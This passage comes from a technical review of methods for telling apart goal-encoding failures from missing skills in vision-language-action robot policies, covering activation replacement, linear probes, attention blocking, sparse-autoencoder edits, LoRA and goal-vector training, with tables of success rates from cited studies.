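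In Grant and colleagues' same-scene condition, both rollouts share a scene but have instructions for different objects. They report that the recorded activations steered every model with separate language and action pathways towards the source rollout's object. However, the rates they tabulate for π0.5 come from copying between rollouts of the same task. Success rates were 75.2% to 91.0% across four suites, at most 11 percentage points below normal in any suite, so copying does not necessarily disrupt this model.

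In the cross-task condition, both the task and the scene differed. For π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The robot completed the destination task in only 2.6% of 1,968 episodes. To find out what it did instead, they compared its movements with normal rollouts of both tasks. At each step, they calculated

Δ = cos(a, a_source) − cos(a, a_destination)

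where a is the robot's action and the cosine measures how closely two actions point in the same direction. The override rate is the share of comparisons that favour the source, leaving out near-ties. It was 99.6% for π0.5, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and 99.8% for X-VLA, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

Some of these figures depend heavily on whether near-ties are counted. With near-ties included, the rate stayed at 99.6% for π0.5 but fell to 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 39.5% for X-VLA. The evidence that recorded activations take over the robot's movements is therefore much stronger for π0.5 than for the other models.

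### A goal or a recorded motion?

If a recorded activation encodes the goal "pick up the bowl", the robot should look for the bowl in the new scene, but if it encodes a motion, the robot should repeat the old path. Grant and colleagues conclude from the cross-task results that the activations contain a motor program tied to positions in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move.

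The experiment's design almost guarantees that the results for π0.5 support the first part of this conclusion. The final layer of the action expert feeds directly into the action output, so once the experimenter overwrites that layer's activations, the new scene has almost no way to influence the movement. π0.5 generates actions by refining random noise in several passes. Grant and colleagues found that if they also reused the noise from the source rollout, the network produced exactly the source's action. In that case, copying the activations amounts to playing back the recorded motor commands, and the result would be the same whether or not the model understood its goal.

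Their test on a real robot shows the same thing. They fine-tuned π0.5 for a UR10e arm, recorded a rollout, and then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without them, given the instruction for the same task, it reached the object in its new position. This policy could therefore adjust to a moved object, unlike the four models in Li's test. The fixed positions came from the recorded activations, so the experiment is poor evidence that the policy itself was tied to them.

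Mixing recorded activations with live ones is more informative than full replacement, because the scene keeps some influence. When Grant and colleagues mixed the two equally, 34 of 35 simulated episodes still followed the source more closely than the destination. With the recorded activations at quarter strength, only 4 of 35 did. But an episode can follow the source's direction of movement without completing the source's task. When they put the recorded steps in random order in another test, 87.0% of episodes still counted as following the source. A robot that reaches, grasps and releases in random order would be unlikely to move anything, so a high override rate should not count as evidence of skill.

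The better candidate for a goal embedding lies earlier in the network. In a separate experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited one layer of the vision-language part. For most models, they edited only the positions of the instruction's tokens. The action module still had to produce the movement, using live camera images. They tried several edits. One added, at each position, the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. Another, which worked for π0.5, added a single direction shared by all positions. The table shows in how many episodes the robot completed the chosen task.

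| What the model received | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler and the goal edit | 113 of 150 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler and a random edit of equal size | 6 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

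For π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T, the edit restored the chosen goal without specifying the movements. SmolVLA completed 26 of 50 episodes with position-by-position edits and none with the filler alone. A single shared direction had no effect on SmolVLA at any strength, although it worked on π0.5. In π0.5, a pilot found no effect at layers 9 and 13, but edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, so testing only the pilot's layers would have missed the effect.

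The edits came from successful rollouts of the same task in the same scene. They are a useful check on the method because they show that a goal code can trigger a behaviour the robot already performs on instruction. But they don't show whether the robot could achieve an unseen goal, or whether the code represents an object or its usual location.

### Controls for a successful replacement

Any large disturbance might push a policy into a familiar behaviour that happens to be the right one. To test this, an experimenter can insert random vectors of the same size as the replacement embedding. Grant and colleagues did this in the last two layers of π0.5's action expert. Over 200 episodes, the movements were closer to the source task in 45.5%, about the rate expected by chance. The random vectors also cut success on the destination task from 95% to 30% in LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to 0% in LIBERO-Object.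 When a candidate embedding fails, the experimenter should also compare its score with that of random vectors, because the disturbance itself may have caused the failure.

Random vectors are an incomplete control because a real goal code might make the robot act more purposefully regardless of which goal it encodes. Embeddings of irrelevant goals control for this. In the goal-editing experiment, edits from other tasks almost never led to the chosen task, so the content of the edit mattered. Li reports no equivalent test with blends of unrelated tasks, but the robot went to the particular places specified by the two codes, which makes a general effect unlikely.

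Swapping in both directions guards against mistaking a default behaviour for a successful swap. If a robot tends to stack blocks whenever something disturbs it, inserting the code for stacking will seem to work, but inserting another task's code while it stacks will not. Grant and colleagues tested a UR10e on two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When the robot was instructed to put the toy in the bowl, activations recorded from the block task made it stack the blocks in all 26 trials. In the other direction, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the eight failures, the arm reached for the toy but didn't grip it properly. A recorded motion can't correct for a slight difference in how a soft toy lies, so these failures are weak evidence of a missing skill. Without the recorded activations, the robot never performed the other task in 49 trials, and with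 random vectors it did so once in 48.

Moving the objects shows whether the replacement embedding refers to an object or a place. When Grant and colleagues swapped the positions of two blocks, the robot stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. An experimenter who finds a vector by searching in some layouts should likewise test it unchanged in others. Suppose the robot picks up the juice in nine of the ten layouts used in the search. If it also does so in eight of ten new layouts, the vector probably directs it to the juice. If it succeeds in only two, the vector probably encodes a path that happened to suit the first ten.

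Besides the limits on permitted embeddings, a search needs a limit on the number of attempts. Two trial searches can test whether these limits are sensible. In the first, the experimenter hides the embedding of a familiar goal and searches for a replacement. If the search can't recover a behaviour that the agent certainly has, its failure on the unseen goal is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill. In the second, the experimenter searches for an embedding that produces a behaviour the agent almost certainly never learned, such as tying a knot for a robot that has only moved objects about. If this search succeeds, the permitted embeddings give so much control that success on the unseen goal would not show that the agent had the skill.

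## Reading the goal encoding with probes

Replacing an embedding can show that a frozen policy would do better with a different one, but not what was wrong with the original. To find out, an experimenter can train a probe to read a property of the goal, such as the requested object, from the policy's activations. This takes no search and few rollouts. However, the action module may not extract the same information from the activations as the probe does.

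### Training and testing a probe

The experimenter runs the frozen policy under many combinations of scene and instruction, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording with the property of interest. A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset b for each possible label c, and it predicts the label with the highest score:

predicted label = argmax over c of (w_c · h + b_c)

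Here h is the recorded activation vector. The experimenter fits the weights on some of the recordings and measures accuracy on the rest.

Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 this way, averaging the activations over the instruction's tokens. Their LIBERO-Object set had ten scenes with six requested objects each, for 60 combinations. Each of the ten grocery items was the requested object in six combinations, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A second set, from a real robot, had six scenes and six objects.

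The test recordings are essential because h usually has far more components than there are recordings. With 60 recordings and 2,000 components, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. High accuracy on new recordings means some weighted sum of the activations separates the labels. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the information may be there in a form a linear probe can't detect.

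### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. To test for memorising, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

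A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model because the network could also learn arbitrary labels.

The same check works for a robot's goal embedding. Suppose a probe uses the embedding to predict whether each of 40 requested objects is a drink or a food. For the control task, the experimenter labels each object's name by coin flip and uses that label in every scene. If a linear probe scores 96% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, the embedding probably groups drinks together. If a larger probe scores 97% and 95%, it may just have memorised the 40 names.

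*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for such a task only memorises each word's fixed label, whereas in a real task a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

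A control task is little help when probing for the identity of the requested object, because each object name has one fixed label, so random labels are about as easy to learn as the real ones. A probe can read the object from the instruction's activations as long as the network hasn't erased the word. It is more informative to probe for properties that depend on both the instruction and the scene, such as the requested object's location.

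### Requesting another object in the same scene

Jiang and colleagues compared what their probes could read with the robots' behavior in their target-replacement experiment, where the instruction names a different visible object but the scene stays the same. They tested the two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are policies that also learn to predict future camera images.

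| Setting and model | Went for the original object | Completed that task | Went for the requested object | Completed that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, π0.5 | 86.5% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 90.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, FastWAM | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object, LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 80.8% | 74.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
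| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 90.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Missing skill is a poor explanation for the preference for the original object. All the objects appear in the training data, and when π0.5 went for the requested object in simulation, it completed the task about 88% of the time. Those may have been the easier cases, though.

The probes nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on robot data, and they identified the scene almost as well. The models therefore had not lost the object's name, but this result does not show that they had linked the name to the right object in the camera image.

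Jiang and colleagues also checked whether changing the instruction affected how the models computed actions. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations, which gave a provisional action at every layer. Naming an absent object changed these actions least, naming another visible object changed them more, and an unrelated sentence changed them most. The models were therefore sensitive to the instruction. But Jiang and colleagues measured only the size of the change, not its direction, and used one successful rollout per model.

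Next, they estimated how much each input contributes to the action through attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. They added up these contributions over all layers and calculated the share that came from the instruction tokens.

| Model | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated two-armed robot) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6% to 27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
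| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5% to 23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

An instruction with a small share can still have a large effect. In RoboTwin's standard setting, an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%, even though the instruction's share was only about 1.7%. In one example, attention from the requested object's name stayed on the original object, which the robot then grasped. Jiang and colleagues caution that none of these analyses establishes what caused the failures.

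### Measuring how much of the code follows the scene

A probe can find the requested object even when that object accounts for only a small part of the variation in the activations. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation follows the scene and how much follows the target. They broke the instruction activations into 12 components and used the same components before and after fine-tuning to compare the two.

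For each component, they fitted three regressions, which predicted its strength from the scene, from the target, and from both. R² is the share of the component's variance that a regression explains. The unique shares are:

scene's unique share = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

target's unique share = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

The subtraction matters when the two factors overlap. Each LIBERO-Object scene offered only six of the ten objects, so knowing the scene helps predict the target. R²(scene) alone would include some variation that the target could explain equally well.

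In the following invented example, two scenes each contain milk and soup, and the entries show how strong three components are under each instruction.

| Component | Milk, scene 1 | Milk, scene 2 | Soup, scene 1 | Soup, scene 2 | Scene's unique share | Target's unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| B | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

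Component A averages 5, and its squared deviations add up to 40. It averages 2 for milk and 8 for soup, and predicting from these two averages explains 36 of the 40, so R²(target) is 0.9. The scene averages, 4 and 6, explain the other 4. Target and scene together explain all of the variation, so the scene's unique share is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1.

A shift from A to B resembles what Jiang and colleagues found after fine-tuning. At every layer they analysed from the second onward, the scene's unique share rose and the target's fell for all 12 components. Similarly, in a two-dimensional map of π0.5's activations, instructions for the same object clustered together before fine-tuning, but afterwards they clustered mainly by scene in the middle layers.

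Some of each unique share may be noise. With 60 combinations and ten scenes, adding the scene labels would on average explain about 15% of the variance in random data. The same is true of the ten target labels, so noise can't easily explain why one share rose while the other fell.

The measure has a more serious limit, as component C shows. This component responds to particular pairings of object and scene, so it is the clearest entangled encoding of the three, yet both its unique shares are zero because the regressions add a scene effect to a target effect and have no term for the pairing. The measure can therefore show that the scene has come to dominate the code, but it can miss a code that binds an object to a scene. An experimenter could detect such binding by recording each pairing several times with small changes to the image and testing whether a term for the pairing explains more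 variation than the noise does.

### Present, used and organised for new combinations

These results show whether the activations contain the information and how much of their variation it explains, but not whether the policy uses it. To test that, the experimenter has to change the information in the activations and see whether the robot behaves differently.

To handle an unseen goal, the agent also needs a goal encoding that carries over to new combinations of attributes. An experimenter can test this by withholding some combinations from a probe's training data. For example, they could train a probe to detect "red" from the encodings of instructions about red circles, red cylinders and objects of other colours, then test it on red squares. If its accuracy falls from 98% to near chance, the code for "red" depends on the shape. If its accuracy stays high, the code carries over to red squares,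 although the action module may still fail to use it.

A random split between training and test recordings can't reveal this difference, because the probe was probably trained on both red squares and squares of other colours. The probe could be nearly perfectly accurate even if the network had a separate code for every familiar combination.

### A representation the actor never reads

You can learn little about a failure from studying a representation that the actor, the network that chooses actions, doesn't receive. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that learn an encoding ψ, in which distance reflects how readily the agent can get from one state to another. The paper's own method gives the actor the direction and distance in ψ from the current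 state to the goal, while the baseline, contrastive reinforcement learning, gives it the goal's raw coordinates.

They mapped the distance to the goal in ψ for a simulated ant in a maze. For both agents, the distances followed the corridors around the walls. The baseline's low-distance region along the route to the goal was more diffuse than their method's, especially in a training run where the baseline failed.

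Swaminathan and colleagues note that the baseline's actor doesn't depend on ψ. Replacing ψ with random numbers after training would leave the baseline's actions exactly the same, so finding a blurred goal encoding doesn't show that the blurring caused the failure. The encoding could still be related to the failure, because ψ helps to train the actor by scoring its actions. To test this, an experimenter would have to change ψ during training and compare the resulting actors.

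For the direction-conditioned agent, a fault in ψ can affect behaviour directly. In AntSoccer, where the ant must move a ball to a target, this agent did worse than the baseline. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to early training data in which the ball rarely moved, so that ψ learned little about which changes bring the ball closer to its target. An experimenter could test this explanation by correcting the direction given to the frozen actor.

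### Blocking the routes from instruction to action

In a VLA, the action module may have access to a representation but get the same information elsewhere. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blocking attention between groups of tokens while the robot performed its usual tasks. The table gives π0.5's success rates over 200 rollouts per suite. LIBERO-10 contains the longer tasks.

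| What they blocked | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Actions reading the instruction tokens | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Exchange between instruction and image tokens | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Both of these | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| Actions reading the image tokens | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

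LIBERO-Goal is the most informative suite because its scene doesn't reveal the task. On this suite, π0.5 did just as well when its actions had no direct access to the instruction tokens, but it almost always failed when those tokens couldn't exchange information with the image tokens. The instruction therefore seems to guide π0.5 mainly by changing how the network represents the image.

This helps explain Jiang and colleagues' results. Their probes read the instruction tokens, but π0.5's actions may need little directly from those tokens. Their attention shares may also understate the instruction's influence, because instruction information that passes through the image tokens counts as the image's contribution. OpenVLA works differently, since blocking its actions from reading the text reduced success to zero in all four suites.

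The LIBERO-10 results show why a collapse in success is hard to interpret. Blocking the exchange alone reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct route as well raised it to 71.5%. With both routes closed, no information from the instruction could reach the actions, so losing that information can't explain the drop to zero. The instruction tokens had probably developed abnormal activations without the image, which then disrupted the actions. Shi and colleagues present their method as a test of whether a pathway is necessary under a particular intervention, not of whether it is sufficient.

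### Strengthening the signal for the requested object

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, tested whether the image tokens of world-action models encode the target. For each image patch that showed an object, their probe predicted whether that object was the requested one. They averaged its accuracy on requested and other objects, so guessing would score 50%. In a model that often failed to follow changed instructions, the probe scored 51.5% on average across layers. It scored 77.5% after the model was fine-tuned on demonstrations that paired the same starting scene with different instructions.

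The low score did not mean that the information was absent. Ji and colleagues isolated it by giving the model the same image twice and requesting object A the first time and object B the second. Let Δ_A be the activations at A's patches minus those at B's when the instruction requests A, and Δ_B the same difference when it requests B. Then

Δ_A = U + I and Δ_B = U − I, so I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and U = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2

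I is the part that changes with the instruction, while U stays the same and combines the objects' different appearances with any preference for the object the robot usually takes. At one layer of OpenWAM, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U a length of 26.1. If a probe weighted both fully, A's advantage over B would be 29.5 when the instruction requested A and 22.7 when it requested B. The probe would choose A both times and be right half the time, even though the instruction's signal is consistent.

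With the weights frozen, Ji and colleagues then amplified I at the requested object's patches. On the picking tasks of LIBERO-CF, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and it reached the requested object in 80.0% of runs, up from 7.0%. In a second experiment, they shifted the patches of both objects along U, which raised the success rate to 50.8%. The frozen policy could already perform about half the tasks, so much of the original failure was an encoding failure.

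Ji and colleagues argue that the instruction's signal influences behaviour, but that a learned preference for the usual object outweighs it. Their first experiment supports this better than the second. Since U includes the objects' appearances, shifting the patches along it may simply make the requested object look like the usual one to the policy. Both edits also require the experimenter to specify which patches show the requested object, which the policy would normally have to work out.

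They also trained the models with a probe-like objective that rewarded them for making the requested object easy to identify. OpenWAM's success rate on all of LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, although the extra data contained no demonstrations of the requested tasks. The length of I grew from 3.4 to 14.1, while the length of U fell only to 22.9, and each kept roughly its original direction. This suggests that training mainly strengthened an existing signal. But because training changed the policy's weights, the result is weaker evidence about the original skills than the edits are.

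### Erasing and scaling individual features

To erase a probed direction w of length 1, an experimenter subtracts its contribution from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

If the robot still fetches the requested object after we edit the probe's direction out of the network's activations, the network may never have used that direction, or it may encode the same information elsewhere. If the robot fails, the edit may have removed the information or damaged something else that the direction encoded.

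Sparse autoencoders offer smaller units to edit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained them on OpenVLA and π0.5. To scale a chosen feature by α, they add only the resulting change to the original activations:

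h′ = h + (α − 1)z d

Here z is the feature's current strength and d is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 amplify it. Adding only the change preserves whatever the autoencoder did not capture.

The tiny share of variance that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can be essential to behaviour. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success fell from 68.0% to zero, even though the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance. In π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested. The OpenVLA result is another reason for caution with unique-variance measures, because the target's share of the variance can fall without the target becoming less important to the policy.

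The effect of editing individual features also varied between models and between parts of the same model. In OpenVLA, suppressing single features linked to events such as grasping measurably lowered success. In π0.5, editing single features in the vision-language part had little effect, but performance collapsed when Jin and colleagues edited action-expert features chosen by almost any of their rankings. The small effect may mean that other features carry the same information, and the collapse may reflect general damage to movement.

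To tell a specific effect from general damage, an experimenter needs comparable tasks that shouldn't depend on the edited feature. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) used this control for features linked to hazards. Suppressing one such feature greatly reduced unsafe behaviour on related tasks but had little effect on matched harmless ones. Similarly, erasing a direction for "milk" should stop a robot from fetching milk on request but not from fetching juice from the same place.

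## Retraining only the goal side or only the action side

Another way to locate the fault is to train one part of the network on the failed goal and freeze the rest. If the agent learns the goal quickly when only its goal encoder is trained, the frozen action module could probably already produce the behaviour.

### Comparing three copies of the agent

The experimenter makes three copies of the failed agent. In the first, they freeze the action module and train the goal encoder on examples of the failed goal. In the second, they freeze the goal encoder and train the action module. In the third, they train both. All three copies get the same examples, and the experimenter measures success from new starting states as the number of examples grows.

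The copies should also have similar numbers of trainable weights, because a larger part can fit the examples more easily. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this possible by freezing a weight matrix W and learning a correction, W′ = W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, it has a million weights, but if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction has only 16,000. By choosing the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, the experimenter can give a large goal encoder and a small action module about the same number of trainable weights.

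Suppose a robot puts a mug in a cupboard in only 5% of rollouts, and training gives these results:

| Part that trains | Before training | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal encoder | 5% | 60% | 64% |
| Action module | 5% | 15% | 70% |
| Both | 5% | 58% | 92% |

The early gain from training the goal encoder suggests an encoding failure, because ten examples are probably too few to teach a new movement. But the copy with only its goal encoder retrained levels off at 64%, while the copy with both parts retrained reaches 92%. In the remaining cases, the robot may need a movement that the frozen action module can't produce, such as reaching under a low shelf.

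If training the goal encoder had brought no gain, the robot might lack the skill, or the training might have gone wrong. To check the training, the experimenter can give a familiar goal a made-up name and train the goal encoder on examples of it. The robot already has the skill for that goal, so if it can't learn the new name, its failure on the mug is only weak evidence of a missing skill.

Success from training the action module is harder to interpret because this training can also make up for a bad embedding. Suppose the encoder places "open the green door" very close to "open the red door". An action module that can already open doors may simply learn to go to the green door when it receives that slightly different vector. To distinguish this from learning a new skill, the experimenter can test other failed goals that need the same movement. Performance on those goals should also improve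 if the module has learned to open doors, but probably won't if it has only learned a new response to one vector.

Training only the goal encoder can mislead in the opposite way, by making a missing skill look like a goal-encoding problem. A VLA's goal encoder usually receives the camera image, so it can learn to steer the arm step by step through a movement the action module never learned. This should take many examples, so improvement after a few examples is better evidence of an existing skill than improvement after many.

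### Bilinear value networks

Hong and colleagues ran an early version of this test on a value function. Their bilinear value network calculates the value of an action as the dot product of two vectors:

Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a)ᵀ φ(s, g)

The network f describes what happens after action a in state s, and φ describes where the agent should go from s to reach the goal g. Each produces 16 numbers. The usual alternative is a monolithic network, which takes the state, action and goal together as one input.

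A two-dimensional example shows why the split might help with unseen goals. Suppose f gives the agent's displacement on a grid, so a step east is (1, 0) and a step north is (0, 1). For a goal to the north-east, φ might be (0.6, 0.8). North then scores 0.8 and east 0.6, so the agent goes north. If a new goal lies to the south-west, changing φ to (−0.6, −0.8) gives south the highest score without any change to f.

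Training φ can't fix every failure. Suppose the agent in the same example also has a push action, but nothing moved when it pushed during training, so f(push) is (0, 0). Pushing then scores zero for every φ. At least one of the four steps always scores zero or more, so no φ can make pushing the single best action.

Hong and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated robot arm that pushes, slides or lifts an object to a target position. They divided the goals in two ways:

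- **Left to right:** the agent trained on goals in the left half of the workspace and then had to learn those in the right half.
- **Near to far:** the agent trained on goals within a fixed distance of the centre, such as 0.15 simulator units for pushing, and then had to learn those farther away.

They switched off hindsight relabelling during the initial training. Otherwise, whenever the object accidentally ended up on the right, relabelling would have turned that position into a training goal, and the right-hand goals would no longer have been unseen. They switched it back on when the agents started learning the new goals.

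When both f and φ could change, the bilinear network learned the new goals faster than the monolithic one. With only φ trained, the bilinear network also beat the monolithic one, but its success rate levelled off well below what it reached with both trained. The two networks sometimes started from different success rates, such as 81% for the monolithic network and 48% for the bilinear one on left-hand sliding goals.

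Hong and colleagues conclude that the network had only partly separated the effects of actions from the route to the goal. They suggest two reasons, limited data and the ambiguity of the split, since doubling f and halving φ leaves Q unchanged. The ambiguity is a weak explanation for the plateau, because φ can adapt to the fixed scale of a frozen f. The more serious limit is probably that, in each state, Q can only be a weighted sum of the 16 functions of the action that f has learned. If pushing an object to the far right depends on a difference between actions that these functions don't capture, retraining φ can't add it.

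It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a better encoding of the goal. Because φ takes both the state and the goal as input, training it can also teach the agent about the environment, such as the way around an obstacle. Removing the state from φ would make the test cleaner, but Hong and colleagues found that this version performed worse. φ(g) gives the agent the same direction vector in every state, so f has to account for all the differences between states.

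f is part of the value function, and a separate policy network chooses the actions. Hong and colleagues describe fine-tuning the policy along with the value function, so freezing f probably did not freeze the agent's skills. The plateau is better evidence about what the value function could reuse than about what the arm could do.

Their closest experiment to the reverse test moved agents between tasks with similar objectives but different physics. Pushing and sliding both require the arm to get an object to a target, but the sliding table has less friction. They reset f to random weights, started φ from its trained weights, and trained both. In four of six transfers, this led to higher final success than keeping all the old weights. They suggest that the benefit was limited because φ depends on the state. For example, φ may have learned in one task to favour lifting an object when it is close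 to its target, while the next task requires pushing it.

### Training only a goal vector

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by freezing the whole network and training a single goal vector, which can't change with the state. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, did this with GROOT and STEVE-1, two agents that play the video game Minecraft. An agent attempts a task about 100 times with its original embedding, g₀. The method then pairs the best runs, τ⁺, with the worst, τ⁻, and adjusts the embedding g to reduce the loss

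L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(τ⁺ | g)/π(τ⁺ | g₀)] − log[π(τ⁻ | g)/π(τ⁻ | g₀)]

Here π(τ | g) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in run τ, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start, g equals g₀, so Δ is zero and the loss is 0.69. If a new embedding doubles the probability of the good run's actions and halves that of the bad run's, Δ is log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

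Across 17 tasks, the trained vectors improved GROOT's scores by an average of 72.0% and STEVE-1's by 81.6%. These gains are relative, so tasks with low starting scores inflate the averages. On one task, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a gain of 517%. Still, every gain came from a frozen policy with one fixed vector, so the gains are evidence of an encoding gap.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the vectors with full fine-tuning of GROOT on six tasks together. The table shows success rates for two of the tasks, in environments like the training ones and in new ones with different layouts and starting conditions.

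| Task and environment | Original policy | Trained goal vector | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, familiar | 31.0% | 44.6% | 66.8% |
| Task A, new | 20.0% | 23.4% | 18.6% |
| Task B, familiar | 31.2% | 39.8% | 44.2% |
| Task B, new | 20.8% | 21.6% | 31.4% |

On task A, the score from training only the goal vector levelled off 22 points below full fine-tuning in the familiar environments, but the gap vanished in new ones. Full fine-tuning had probably adapted the policy to the training environments instead of teaching it a general skill. On task B, the advantage of full fine-tuning carried over to the new environments, which fits a missing skill much better. An experimenter who compares goal-side training with full retraining should therefore test both in environments used to train neither, since the familiar environments alone would have suggested a missing skill on task A.

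The choice of training objective can also make an existing skill look missing. On one task, training the vector to imitate only the successful runs cut GROOT's score from 42.0% to 18.2%, while the preference loss raised it to 57.2%. But the preference method needs some successful runs to learn from. Zhao and colleagues excluded tasks with a success rate of zero and acknowledge that the original policy must have at least a marginal ability to do the task. For a goal that the agent never reaches, the experimenter would have to provide demonstrations.

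### Soft prompts

For VLAs, the nearest equivalent is a soft prompt, a few trainable vectors inserted among the ordinary input tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for a frozen π0.5 on three simulated manipulation tasks, with ten demonstrations of each. With a prompt at the start of the language model's input, the policy's success rate was only 1.7%. A prompt that also reached the action expert matched or beat LoRA on the two tasks that π0.5 could barely do. On the third task, which π0.5 could already do, the prompt made the policy worse, while LoRA improved it.

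The input prompt may have scored low because it was hard to train rather than because the skill was missing. In the same paper's experiments on finding objects in images, moving the trainable vectors to different positions in the input changed the average score from 6.9 to 12.4 out of 100. The longer prompt's success is also ambiguous. All of π0.5's weights stayed frozen, but vectors inserted into the action expert can influence movement directly, so the longer prompt doesn't test only the goal side.

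Other uses of prompts have similar problems when used as diagnostic tests. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), the prompt-training baseline also trains the layer that outputs actions, so a gain could come from the goal side or the action side. *MAP-VLA* (2025) keeps the VLA frozen but adds prompts derived from demonstrations, and these prompts might carry details of the movement as well as the goal.

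On medical images, neither soft prompts nor LoRA scored above 1.0. A specialist detector fine-tuned on the same small number of images scored 35.3, so the examples were informative enough to teach the task to another network. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* takes this as a sign that the general-purpose model lacked the necessary knowledge. That explanation is more plausible than a badly worded request, because slightly changing the model's weights with LoRA didn't help either.

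### Training new combinations without new demonstrations

The three-copy test needs examples of the failed goal, which can teach the agent a new skill as well as reveal one it already has. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs to follow new combinations of instructions without demonstrations of those combinations.

They started with published models already trained on LIBERO-Goal and chose five pairings of a familiar object with a familiar destination that were absent from the training tasks. π0 completed 94.6% of the familiar pick-and-place tasks but only 2.9% of the new ones. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.4% to 50.9%. π0.5 put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet in 78.7% of rollouts, while π0 never did. When π0.5 failed, it usually completed a training task with the same object, such as putting the wine bottle on the rack instead of the stove.

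Yang and colleagues then built a simulated benchmark with four coloured cubes and four plates of the same colours. The training data contains 50 demonstrations for each of the four matching pairs, such as the yellow cube on the yellow plate. The other 12 pairs are used for testing. The next table gives success rates on these 12 pairs, with rates on the four demonstrated pairs in brackets. In the first three rows, the action expert is trained in full, and only the treatment of the vision-language model differs.

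| Training method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4% (100.0%) | 2.8% (100.0%) | 1.1% (98.8%) |
| LoRA on the vision-language model | 46.3% (100.0%) | 1.0% (97.5%) | 2.6% (97.8%) |
| Frozen vision-language model | 21.1% (99.0%) | 3.0% (48.2%) | 2.2% (92.3%) |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 66.5% (96.3%) | 6.8% (50.5%) | 4.9% (88.7%) |
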